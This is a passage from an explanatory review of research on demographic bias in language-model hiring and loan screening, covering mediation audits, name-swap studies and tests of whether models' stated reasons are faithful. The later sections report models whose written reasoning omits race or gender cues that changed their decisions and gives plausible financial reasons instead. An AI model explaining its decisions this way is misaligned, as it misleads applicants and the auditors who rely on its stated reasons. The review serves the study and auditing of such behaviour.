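TE, the total effect, is how much the average score would change if the applicants were men instead of women, including any resulting changes in their careers and names. NDE, the natural direct effect, is the part that would remain if their education, experience, names and states stayed as they would be for women. NIE, the natural indirect effect, is the part that comes from changes in those details. BIE is the share of the NIE that comes from qualifications, and its B stands for business necessity, the employer's legal defence. RIE is the share that comes from proxies, and its R stands for redlining.

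To see how the indirect effect is divided, write Y(q, n) for the average score of applicants with the qualifications of group q and the names and states of group n, where 0 means women and 1 means men. If there is no direct effect, then

BIE = ½ [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] + ½ [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

RIE = ½ [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] + ½ [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)].

Each formula averages over the two possible orders of changing the details, as the factorial experiment did for the name line and the descriptions.

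Suppose a program gives every applicant 60 points, adds 2 for each year of experience and subtracts 4 for a woman's name. The women average 6 years of experience and the men average 4.

| | Women's names | Men's names |
|---|---|---|
| Women's experience (6 years) | 68 | 72 |
| Men's experience (4 years) | 64 | 68 |

The real women have women's names and women's experience, so they average 68. The men also average 68, so the total effect is zero. But BIE is −4 because men have less experience, and RIE is +4 because they avoid the penalty for a woman's name. An auditor who compared only the average scores would miss that every woman gets four points less than a man with the same experience.

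Yu and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-4o-mini's scores for accountants. Average scores for White and non-White applicants differed by only 0.12 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. White applicants gained about 1.2 points through education and experience and lost about 1.1 through their names and states.

### The PopResume data

The analysis requires applicants whose race, gender and qualifications are all known, and whose qualifications differ between groups as they do in the population. Collections of real résumés seldom include race or gender, so Yu and colleagues built 60,884 artificial résumés. They started with employed people aged 18 to 44 in a 2023 Census Bureau survey, which gave each person's gender, race, age, state and education. They estimated years of experience from another survey that follows American households over time. They took first names from birth-name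 records for the person's gender and age, and surnames from census figures for the person's race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé.

The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Some tests used plain text, some an image of the résumé, and some an image with an artificial photograph of the applicant. Four models scored the résumés in each format. Testing gender and race separately in every occupation gave 120 cases, in which Yu and colleagues identified five patterns:

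| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect without a photograph | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through names and states only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and names or states | 53 of 120 |

A case can fit several patterns or none. Most total effects were smaller than one point out of 100. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, date from 2023 to 2025.

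It is doubtful that the 49 direct effects are really direct. Without a photograph, a model can learn about an applicant's gender or race only from the details on the résumé. If those details stay the same, the model receives the same input, so gender or race has no way to affect its output directly. Even if the models infer gender or race from details such as names and then use it, as Yu and colleagues suggest, the effect would still run through the names.

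The direct effects may instead come from how the researchers simplified the data. To make the estimates more stable, they sorted first names into broad categories, such as typically male, typically female and neutral, and grouped the states into four regions. A model might respond to differences within a category, such as between Texas and Maryland, which are both in the South, and the calculation could count that response as a direct effect. The data also include few men with typically female names, so there is little evidence for estimating how a model would score them.

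Some of the estimates suggest that the calculation did not separate the paths well. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and text résumés for accountants, men gained 5.3 points through the direct path and lost 6.2 through names and states, although their total advantage was only 1.1. All six cases where direct and indirect effects cancelled out also came from résumés without photographs, so the same doubt applies to them. The result for White and non-White accountants is more credible because its estimated direct effect was close to zero.

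A photograph makes a direct effect possible because the model can see the applicant. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect of gender in 8 of 20 comparisons. With InternVL2-8B and construction labourers, the effect rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points in favour of men.

An auditor who can run the model can measure the path through names more simply by putting men's names on women's résumés and scoring them again. In the invented example, the auditor would get the missing 72 directly instead of estimating it. The auditor would still need realistic data to find out how much qualifications differ between the groups.

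### Who decides what counts as a qualification?

Someone has to decide which details are qualifications before the audit, because the calculation cannot determine this. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. Suppose a program scores Black nurses two points lower than White nurses because of the states they live in. If home state counts as a proxy, the audit will report two points of redlining. But nurses need a licence that is valid where they work, so a hospital might argue that home state is a qualification. The audit would then report two points of business necessity for the same program and scores.

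It is not always safe to count education and experience as qualifications either. PopResume counts education as a qualification in all five occupations, but a master's degree is of little use to a construction labourer. Experience usually matters for the job, but it can reflect past discrimination. If employers turned an applicant down at 22 because of her name, she will have less experience to list at 30. An analysis that counts experience as a qualification will treat the resulting disadvantage as legitimate.

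Schools are especially hard to classify because they are both cues and credentials. Suppose an auditor replaces PopResume's fictional schools with real ones and finds that a program scores otherwise identical accountants 70 if they attended a certain historically Black university and 80 if they attended a more selective, mostly White one. The gap is probably partly legitimate and partly redlining, but the audit would treat all of it as legitimate if it counted the school as a qualification, or all of it as redlining if it counted the school as a proxy.

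A third university could help divide the gap. Suppose that it is mostly White, that its graduates pass the professional accounting exam as often as the historically Black university's graduates do, and that the program gives its graduates 76 points. Whatever the exam measures cannot explain the six points between these two universities, but it might explain the other four. The six points could still reflect something relevant that the exam doesn't test, or a reputation unrelated to race.

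Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, count a detail as relevant if the job advertisement lists it as a required or preferred qualification. They had language models write pairs of résumés based on 186 advertisements. In some pairs, one applicant had up to three more of the listed qualifications, and a good screener should choose that applicant. In others, the applicants were equally qualified but had names, awards or memberships that pointed to different groups, and a good screener should declare a tie. Allowing ties also avoids the artefact that forced choices create.

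Using both kinds of pair guards against a misleading result. When comparing software engineers, Llama 3.3 70B declared a tie between equally qualified applicants 96% of the time, so it seemed almost unaffected by cues to race and gender. But when qualifications differed, it chose the better applicant only 72% of the time, mostly because it declared ties in those pairs too. GPT-5 declared a tie between equals 98% of the time and chose the better applicant 94% of the time; for Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 95% and 97%. An audit that varied only the cues to race and gender would have rated the three models about equally and missed that Llama often failed to respond to qualifications.

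Castleman and colleagues describe the clean division into relevant and irrelevant details as an idealised scenario. Job advertisements are a convenient guide to what is relevant, but employers write them, so the tax office that gave extra points for Spanish could make the language count as relevant by listing it, even if hardly any clients needed it. Some of the cues the researchers classed as irrelevant are also debatable, such as "emerging leader" awards from professional associations for particular groups, which many recruiters would count in an applicant's favour. Both applicants in a pair had such an award, so the comparison was still reasonable, but in a real pool only some applicants would have one.

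When people disagree about whether a detail such as an applicant's university is a qualification or a proxy, an auditor can run the analysis both ways. If a penalty for women's names appears both times, it doesn't depend on how the university is classified. If the conclusion changes, the auditor needs evidence about the job, such as whether graduates of different universities do it equally well.

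## Do current models favour or penalise the groups that names suggest?

Most recent audits of hiring decisions find small gaps between names, and they favour Black people and women more often than White people and men. But the direction varies with the model and the task. For example, some models score women higher than men but Black men lower than White men. The best-known result of 2024 showed a strong preference for White names, but it came from a different kind of model.

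### Embedding models in 2024

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They headed each résumé with one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which is about as likely to belong to a Black American as to a White one.

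We can picture the list of numbers that an embedding model produces for a text as an arrow. If the job description has the arrow a and the résumé has the arrow b, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The similarity is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Developers train the model to give related texts similar arrows, so a screening program can shortlist the résumés closest to the job description.

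Across nine occupations, the three models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of cases and women's names in 11.1%, probably 23 and 3 of the 27 combinations of model and occupation. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how strong it was. According to a University of Washington page, the models never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

A chat model might decide differently from an embedding model, even if both were built from the same base model. An embedding model doesn't assess whether a detail matters for the job. Any word, including the name, can slightly change the vector it produces for a résumé, and a slight change can alter the shortlist when scores are close. On average, résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher than résumés from the wrong one. A chat model can follow an instruction to consider only qualifications, and its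 developers have usually trained it not to discriminate. It can also accept or reject both of two similar applicants, whereas a ranking has to put one of them first.

The result for race also depended on which White names the researchers used. In one list, the White names were more common in ordinary text than the Black names, reflecting the sizes of the two populations, while in another the White and Black names were equally common. Switching lists could change which race the models favoured in most cases, so the rarity of some names may explain part of the 85.1%. Shortening the résumés, which makes the name a larger part of the text, increased the number of biased outcomes by 22.2%.

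Outside hiring, chat models of the period also disadvantaged some names. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked models including GPT-4 for advice involving a named person, such as how to negotiate a car purchase. The advice was less favourable for names associated with racial minorities and women, and least favourable for Black women's names.

### Teaching applications in Texas

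*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite pattern in chat models asked to assess job applicants. The researchers obtained 801 applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, by changing the name, title, pronouns and other obvious clues. Eight models then summarised each applicant and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

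The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones, though the racial differences were smaller with the two Mistral models. To check whether the school district's diversity was responsible, the researchers replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia and reran the test with GPT-3.5. The pattern remained, as it did when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidelines.

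In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) also found that seven of the ten models they tested were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. The bias was strongest in healthcare.

### Fourteen models, one test

Gao and colleagues gave the same test to 14 models released between 2023 and April 2026 to see how the direction of bias varies between generations of models. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. They prompted each model to act as an HR manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The model judged each applicant separately, so it could accept or reject both.

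A second test, with 13 of the models, compared men and women in 48,048 pairs. In this table, positive gaps favour White applicants or men, and all gaps are in percentage points:

| Model | Year | "Yes" rate in race test | White minus Black | Only White accepted | Only Black accepted | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
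| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
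| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

Only GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White names. Seven of the 13 later models clearly favoured Black names. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also favoured them slightly, but this could be chance given the number of models tested. The gaps for Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3, GPT-oss-120b and GPT-5.4-mini were too small to distinguish from zero.

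All of these gaps would pass the four-fifths rule. Llama 3.1 had the largest, accepting White applicants at about 93% of the rate for Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted Black applicants at about 98% of the rate for White applicants, but because it accepted nearly everyone, this small gap meant that it rejected Black applicants about a quarter more often than White ones.

### McNemar's test

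To check whether a gap could be chance, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only *discordant* pairs, those in which the model accepted one applicant and rejected the other. If the model has no average preference, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either applicant, like the toss of a coin. With b pairs favouring the White applicant and c favouring the Black one, the test statistic is

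χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, b is 953 and c is 443, so χ² is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. For GPT-oss-120b, χ² is 38² / 2,803, or about 0.5.

GPT-oss-120b therefore shows no average preference between the races, but it gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 pairs (12%). It accepted so few people that both applicants succeeded in only about 1,700 pairs. The model may respond to individual names in ways that cancel out across each group, or its answers may be unstable. Instability is plausible because the model accepted 45% of applicants in the gender test and 13% in the race test, using the same prompt. Submitting each application twice under the same name would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

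McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but each advertisement contributed four. Gao and colleagues allowed for this in a second analysis and reached the same conclusions. They did not allow for the reuse of names, so one or two unusual names could account for part of a small gap.

### Did post-training reverse the bias?

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while 10 of the 12 later models favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku did so most strongly. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no detectable gap.

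Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains both reversals. In post-training, developers use examples and ratings to shape the responses of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In their view, GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a preference for White people and men that it had learned from that text, developers then overcorrected later models, and the most recent ones are moving towards neutrality. The published version of the Texas experiment, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), offers a similar hypothesis.

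Neither study tests it. A direct test would give the same applications to one model before and after post-training, which is possible with some open-weight models. The historical pattern is also weak evidence, since only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. The move towards neutrality appears mainly in OpenAI's models, while GLM-5.1, the newest model in the test, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

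Gao and colleagues also report that models favouring Black names tend to favour women, which could point to a common cause. But the correlation between the two gaps in the table is only about 0.31. Without GPT-3.5-turbo it is −0.07, so the later models that favoured Black names more did not tend to favour women more.

### Black men and Black women

An average for all Black applicants can hide a difference between men and women. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. These are the differences from the average score of White men, after adjusting for qualifications:

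| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.223 |
| Black | −0.303 | +0.379 |

Black men scored 0.303 points lower than White men, but Black women scored 0.156 points higher than White women. These differences average to a penalty of only 0.074 points for Black applicants. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap per model for men and women together, so a small gap in their table could also be the average of opposite effects for men and women.

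GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of 0.3 points could mean that about one résumé in 17 lost five points. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would be accepted. Compared with similar White men, Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to be accepted, while White women would be 1.4 percentage points more likely and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely.

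The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently, but the result suggests that some models released in 2024 still penalised Black men.

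### The wording of the advertisement

The job advertisement can also influence how a model treats different groups. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two versions of each of 20 advertisements. One version used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds. The other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". Six open-weight models acted as recruiters and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate:

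| Wording | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 7.16 | 8.45 | 8.38 | 8.26 |
| Cultural fit | 6.16 | 6.25 | 6.41 | 6.69 |

White candidates had the lowest average score under both wordings, but the other groups' advantage shrank under the second because their scores fell further. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as penalising non-White candidates. When the models played job seekers and rated their interest in the job, the gap between Black and White personas did reverse, with Black personas giving higher ratings than White ones to the inclusive advertisements (8.48 against 8.11) and lower ratings to the others (6.88 against 7.42).

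In a separate test of gender, the models scored women higher than men for advertisements with words like "supportive" (7.53 against 7.11) and slightly lower for advertisements with words like "competitive" (6.72 against 6.85).

The prompts stated each candidate's race or gender, so these results may not apply to names. The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they judged how well a job suited a person. A recruiter could reasonably think that an employer who welcomes underrepresented candidates would suit a Black candidate particularly well, but that would be a poor reason to prefer that candidate when screening applicants.

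### More hireable but less disciplined

Models may respond to names differently in hiring than they generally do. Törnberg inserted names into 211 short biographical texts and had 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 39 yes-or-no questions about the people described, on subjects such as intelligence, personality and employability.

All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. For Arab names the average advantage was 7.6 points. But 18 of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, and 18 rated them as more aggressive, by 1.2 points. 17 models rated people with Asian names higher on intelligence, and 17 rated them lower on leadership.

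Most of these differences are uncertain for any individual model. Törnberg ran 2,964 comparisons, and 116 were statistically significant after correction. The agreement among so many models is stronger evidence, though weaker than 19 independent results would be, because the models all judged the same texts and names.

The advantage in hireability disappeared when Törnberg signalled race through dialect. All 19 models rated the writers of 15 short introductions as less hireable when the text was in African American English than when it was in standard English, by an average of 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to audit, a lower hiring score for a Black name, and left other biases in place. This fits the results well but is another untested hypothesis about post-training. The models may also have treated the dialect as too informal for a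 job application, which would be unfair to its speakers but would not require the models to infer their race.

These ratings matter outside hiring because researchers and companies use language models to label large collections of text. If a model labels the same message as more aggressive when the writer has a Black name, a moderation system or study that relies on those labels will reproduce the error.

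### Why the studies disagree

Findings conflict even among studies of GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured White people and men, Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minorities and women, and An and colleagues found that it favoured women but penalised Black men. The studies used different names, applicants and jobs, and may have used different versions of the model.

The scoring methods differed too. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of the applicants in one study, so the gap between groups reflects how it treated the weakest ones, whereas An and colleagues' cutoff of 80 concerns the strongest third. A model could favour one group among weak applicants and another among strong ones. Gaebler and colleagues applied different cutoffs to GPT-3.5's scores for the unaltered Texas applications. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White ones at a cutoff of 5 and worse at a cutoff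 of 4, though the estimates were imprecise.

A model can favour different groups when it ranks applicants than when it scores them individually. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o favoured Asian applicants when it scored résumés one at a time, but placed Black applicants unusually high when it ranked them. The favoured group can also differ between tasks. GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men in Gao and colleagues' test, but estimated slightly higher pay for the male versions of résumés in Keita and colleagues' salary experiment, perhaps because of how those versions described the applicant's work.

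The choice of comparison can also create an apparent bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without names. Some models scored the named résumés lower for Black, Hispanic and White applicants alike, while others scored them higher for all three groups. An auditor who compared only résumés with Black names to résumés without names could mistake a general reaction to names for a reaction to race.

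These differences could explain much of the disagreement, but nobody has shown which of them do. Gaebler and colleagues found that rewording the prompt or leaving out the summary and interview did not change GPT-3.5's preferences, and An and colleagues found that adding a full job description did not change them either. To find the cause, researchers would have to take two studies that disagree and swap their names, résumés and scoring methods one at a time. An employer cannot safely assume that a published result for the model it uses applies to its own jobs and prompt.

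### What an average of zero can hide

Even if a model accepts two groups equally often, it may weigh their qualifications differently. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found little average discrimination against minority groups, but the same signs of productivity counted more for some groups than for others. For example, a certificate might help one group more and long experience another, leaving the averages equal. Bertrand and Mullainathan found something similar in human employers, who rewarded better credentials more for applicants with White names.

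*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates between demographic groups, so it examined the models' internal activity. It identified a pattern that corresponds to expertise and showed that artificially changing the pattern's strength altered how often the models hired. The internal signals that influenced hiring still differed between groups. This suggests that equal hiring rates in one test may not carry over to another, though it does not show that any applicant was treated unfairly.

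### New biases from feedback

All these experiments test for associations that a model brings to the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested whether models can also develop biases about groups they have never encountered. The researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, adapted a game that psychologists had used with people. The player fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city. For each vacancy, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. The player does not know that every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

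A player who hires a Tufa doctor and sees the hire succeed may choose a Tufa for the next similar job. The other groups then get no chance to show that they would have done equally well. To measure the resulting segregation, Wu and colleagues sorted the jobs into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's jobs that fall into each type, the group's score is

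2 + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The score is 0 if the group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two types, and 2 if they are all of one type. The *stratification index* is the average of this score over groups and games. Random hiring gave an index of 0.25, because a group with only about ten jobs will rarely have a perfectly even spread. Human players reached 0.84, and the most advanced models tested averaged 1.39. OpenAI's o3 had the highest index, at 1.83.

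The jobs each group ended up in mostly varied from game to game, so the models were generally not reacting to the sound of the invented names. Newer and larger models segregated the groups more than older, smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when neither reasoned before answering. The researchers, quoted in Yildirim (2026), *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, attribute this to better models drawing more precise inferences from past outcomes, which makes them more likely to repeat a choice that worked. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

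In the basic game, all applicants are equally good and the player's only goal is successful hires, so repeating a successful choice is not a mistake, even if it leads to segregation. Wu and colleagues therefore ran a version in which each group was best at one type of job, with a success rate of 90%, and worst at another, with 75%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. But four groups and four types of job make 16 combinations, so 40 hires provide an average of 2.5 observations of each, which is too few to reliably tell 90% from 75%.

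Segregation fell sharply in most models when Wu and colleagues added a reward for diversity to the stated goal. It also fell when they gave the models more information about each person. In a version about resettling refugees, adding age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. A real résumé contains far more relevant information than the word "Tufa", so the effect would probably be weaker in ordinary hiring. The risk is greatest for a hiring system that retains data on how earlier recruits performed. After a few disappointing hires from one college, such a system could start to avoid that college's graduates. If most of those graduates were Black, the college would have become a proxy for race without any bias in the training data.

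## Does a model say so when a proxy has changed its decision?

An employer can catch a proxy by reading a model's written reasoning only if the reasoning mentions the proxy. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Gender had evidently changed the choice, but none of the explanations cited it. One cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and another cited the older woman's age and experience.

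Luo and colleagues call an explanation *incomplete* if it omits something that influenced the answer, and *unsound* if it cites something that did not. Both are possible because a model writes its reasoning one token at a time, like any other text, and keeps no separate record of what influenced each word. The applicant's name remains in the input throughout, so it can make the next sentence slightly more favourable without appearing in it, and the decision may then follow from that sentence. Training probably adds to the problem, since people seldom write that they rejected someone because of race, and developers train models not to write it either.

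Omissions matter most when someone relies on the stated reasons. American creditors, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that without a faithful explanation, a lender could give an innocuous reason for a denial that was based on a protected characteristic.

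### An automated search for unverbalised cues

In most audits, the researchers decide in advance which cues to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had language models propose the cues instead. They used 1,336 résumés for a software job, 2,500 artificial loan applications and 1,500 artificial university applications. Seven models released in 2025 reasoned about each application and then accepted or rejected it. The search has five steps:

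1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 and lists features, or *concepts*, that might sway a biased evaluator, such as the ethnicity a name suggests. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the concept added or strengthened and one with it removed or reversed. A third model checks up to 100 of these pairs, and the concept survives only if at least 75% of them differ in little else that could affect the decision.
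3. The tested model judges a sample of unaltered applications. If more than 30% of its responses cite the concept as a reason, the search drops it, because the model is already open about it.
4. The tested model judges both versions, starting with about 200 pairs and adding more in each round. The researchers then apply McNemar's test to the flipped pairs, in which the two decisions differ.
5. Another model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs. The search reports the concept only if the shift is significant and at most 30% of these cases cite the concept as a reason.

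To guard against false alarms, the researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of concepts tested. Claude Sonnet 4 faced 71 concepts in the hiring task, so an effect counted only if chance would produce one that strong less than 0.07% of the time. The project cost about $5,000 in model fees, or $97 per reported effect.

### What the search found

This table shows how much each cue raised the acceptance rate compared with the opposite version. The ranges cover different models and different ways of signalling the same thing.

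| Task | Cue | Models affected | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female name, pronouns or label | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-sounding name or Black organisation | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female applicant | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Correct English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
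| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Female applicant | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Minority ethnicity | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured minorities. Excluding Grok 4.1 Fast, whose three effects were in the same direction, there were 22 gender effects and 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion. These counts overstate the evidence because the search often tested one idea several times. For example, four of Claude Sonnet 4's six hiring effects come from different ways of signalling gender. But the direction agrees with most of the results Gao and colleagues found for models released after 2023. Arcuschin and colleagues also suspect overcorrection in training, again without direct evidence.

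A cue can affect a model's decision without appearing among its stated reasons. In one example, two loan applications both described a 55-year-old janitor named Andre Thompson with an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 found the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", suspected fraud and rejected him. When the application called him African American, the model described the same income as "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Each response, read alone, gives a plausible financial reason for the decision.

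The difference within one pair could be chance, but across 1,490 applications, Claude approved the minority version six percentage points more often. It cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the cases where the decision changed between versions.

The researchers present Spanish, correct English and formal tone as new discoveries. Gemma 3 27B called a holiday loan a "significant red flag" when the applicant wrote casually, but approved it when the same applicant wrote formally. Poor English in a loan application can be a proxy for national origin, and it is weak evidence of whether the applicant will repay.

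The effect of Spanish is harder to interpret because some of the altered résumés added experience in translation or bilingual teaching as well as the language, so QwQ-32B may have been rewarding a skill. In the researchers' example, the model listed "bilingualism" among the applicant's strengths in its reasoning. The effect still counts as unverbalised because the model cited Spanish in only 11.8% of the cases where its decision changed.

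To separate language skills from ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues tested four other models with four languages, using 200 pairs for each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French changed it by −0.5 to +2.0, German by −2.5 to +1.0 and Mandarin by 0 to +5.5. They think this suggests that the models respond partly to the ethnicity Spanish implies. But Spanish is also more useful than French or German to most American employers, and none of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

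### Mentioning race and using it

Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models. In the admissions task, it cited one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 and 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. One response described an applicant called Shanice as "likely underrepresented minority based on name" and counted this in her favour. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes mentioned demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

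The search found no unverbalised effects for Grok in admissions, but race and gender may still have influenced its decisions there, because step 3 had removed 87% of the concepts before anyone measured their influence. One of those removed was the concept that Grok cited in 67.5% of responses. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the bias "operates identically" in Grok and GPT-4.1, but they measured the effect of that concept only in GPT-4.1. Grok's openness gives an auditor something to investigate, but to find out whether its disclaimers about loans are true, the auditor would still have to change the applicant's race and see whether the decision changes.

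The models openly cited some of the cues that had the largest effects. Moving an applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised acceptance by 20 percentage points in one test, and location came up in the reasoning every time the decision changed. Better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in a hiring test and was mentioned in 79% of the responses. Both cues can be proxies for national origin, and both had several times the influence of any cue in the table. An employer who looked only for effects that models don't mention would miss them.

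Training a model to reason at length may not make it more open about such influences. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with an ordinary model built from the same base. On the loan task, the search filtered out about 97% of the concepts that significantly affected each model's decisions, because the model cited them often enough. Each model had three unverbalised effects. An earlier study had found that reasoning models were much more likely than ordinary models to acknowledge an artificial hint, such as a professor's suggested answer. Such a hint is a separate statement that a model can easily refer to, whereas a name may only alter how the model describes an applicant's income.

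### What the search can miss

The quality check in step 2 discarded 235 of the 556 proposed concepts (42%), including 65% of those proposed for hiring. Many of the discarded concepts were hard to separate from qualifications. To vary a school's prestige, for example, the generator often replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year community college degree, which also changed the level of education. Discarding such pairs was sensible, but it left the influence of schools untested. Attempts to vary an applicant's age failed because they also changed the amount of work experience.

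A cue that o3 does not propose also goes untested unless a researcher adds it by hand. o3 saw only 30 applications per task, so it could easily have missed a rare hobby or a regional expression. The search can also miss a cue that o3 does propose. In five runs of the loan task with Gemma 3 12B, it found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice.

The model that checks the reasoning also makes mistakes. Its answers matched those of human judges on 84 of 100 responses. When they differed, the model more often counted a concept as cited when the humans did not, which would hide some unverbalised effects. The exact threshold of 30% matters less, because models tended to cite a concept either very often or hardly at all.

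A model may also cite a proxy for the group. One altered résumé signalled race by adding membership of Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity. If a model cited "community leadership" as its reason for accepting this applicant, a checker looking for mentions of race would probably record that race was not cited. Yet that reason would refer to the line that changed the decision, without showing whether the model had treated the line as evidence of leadership or of race.

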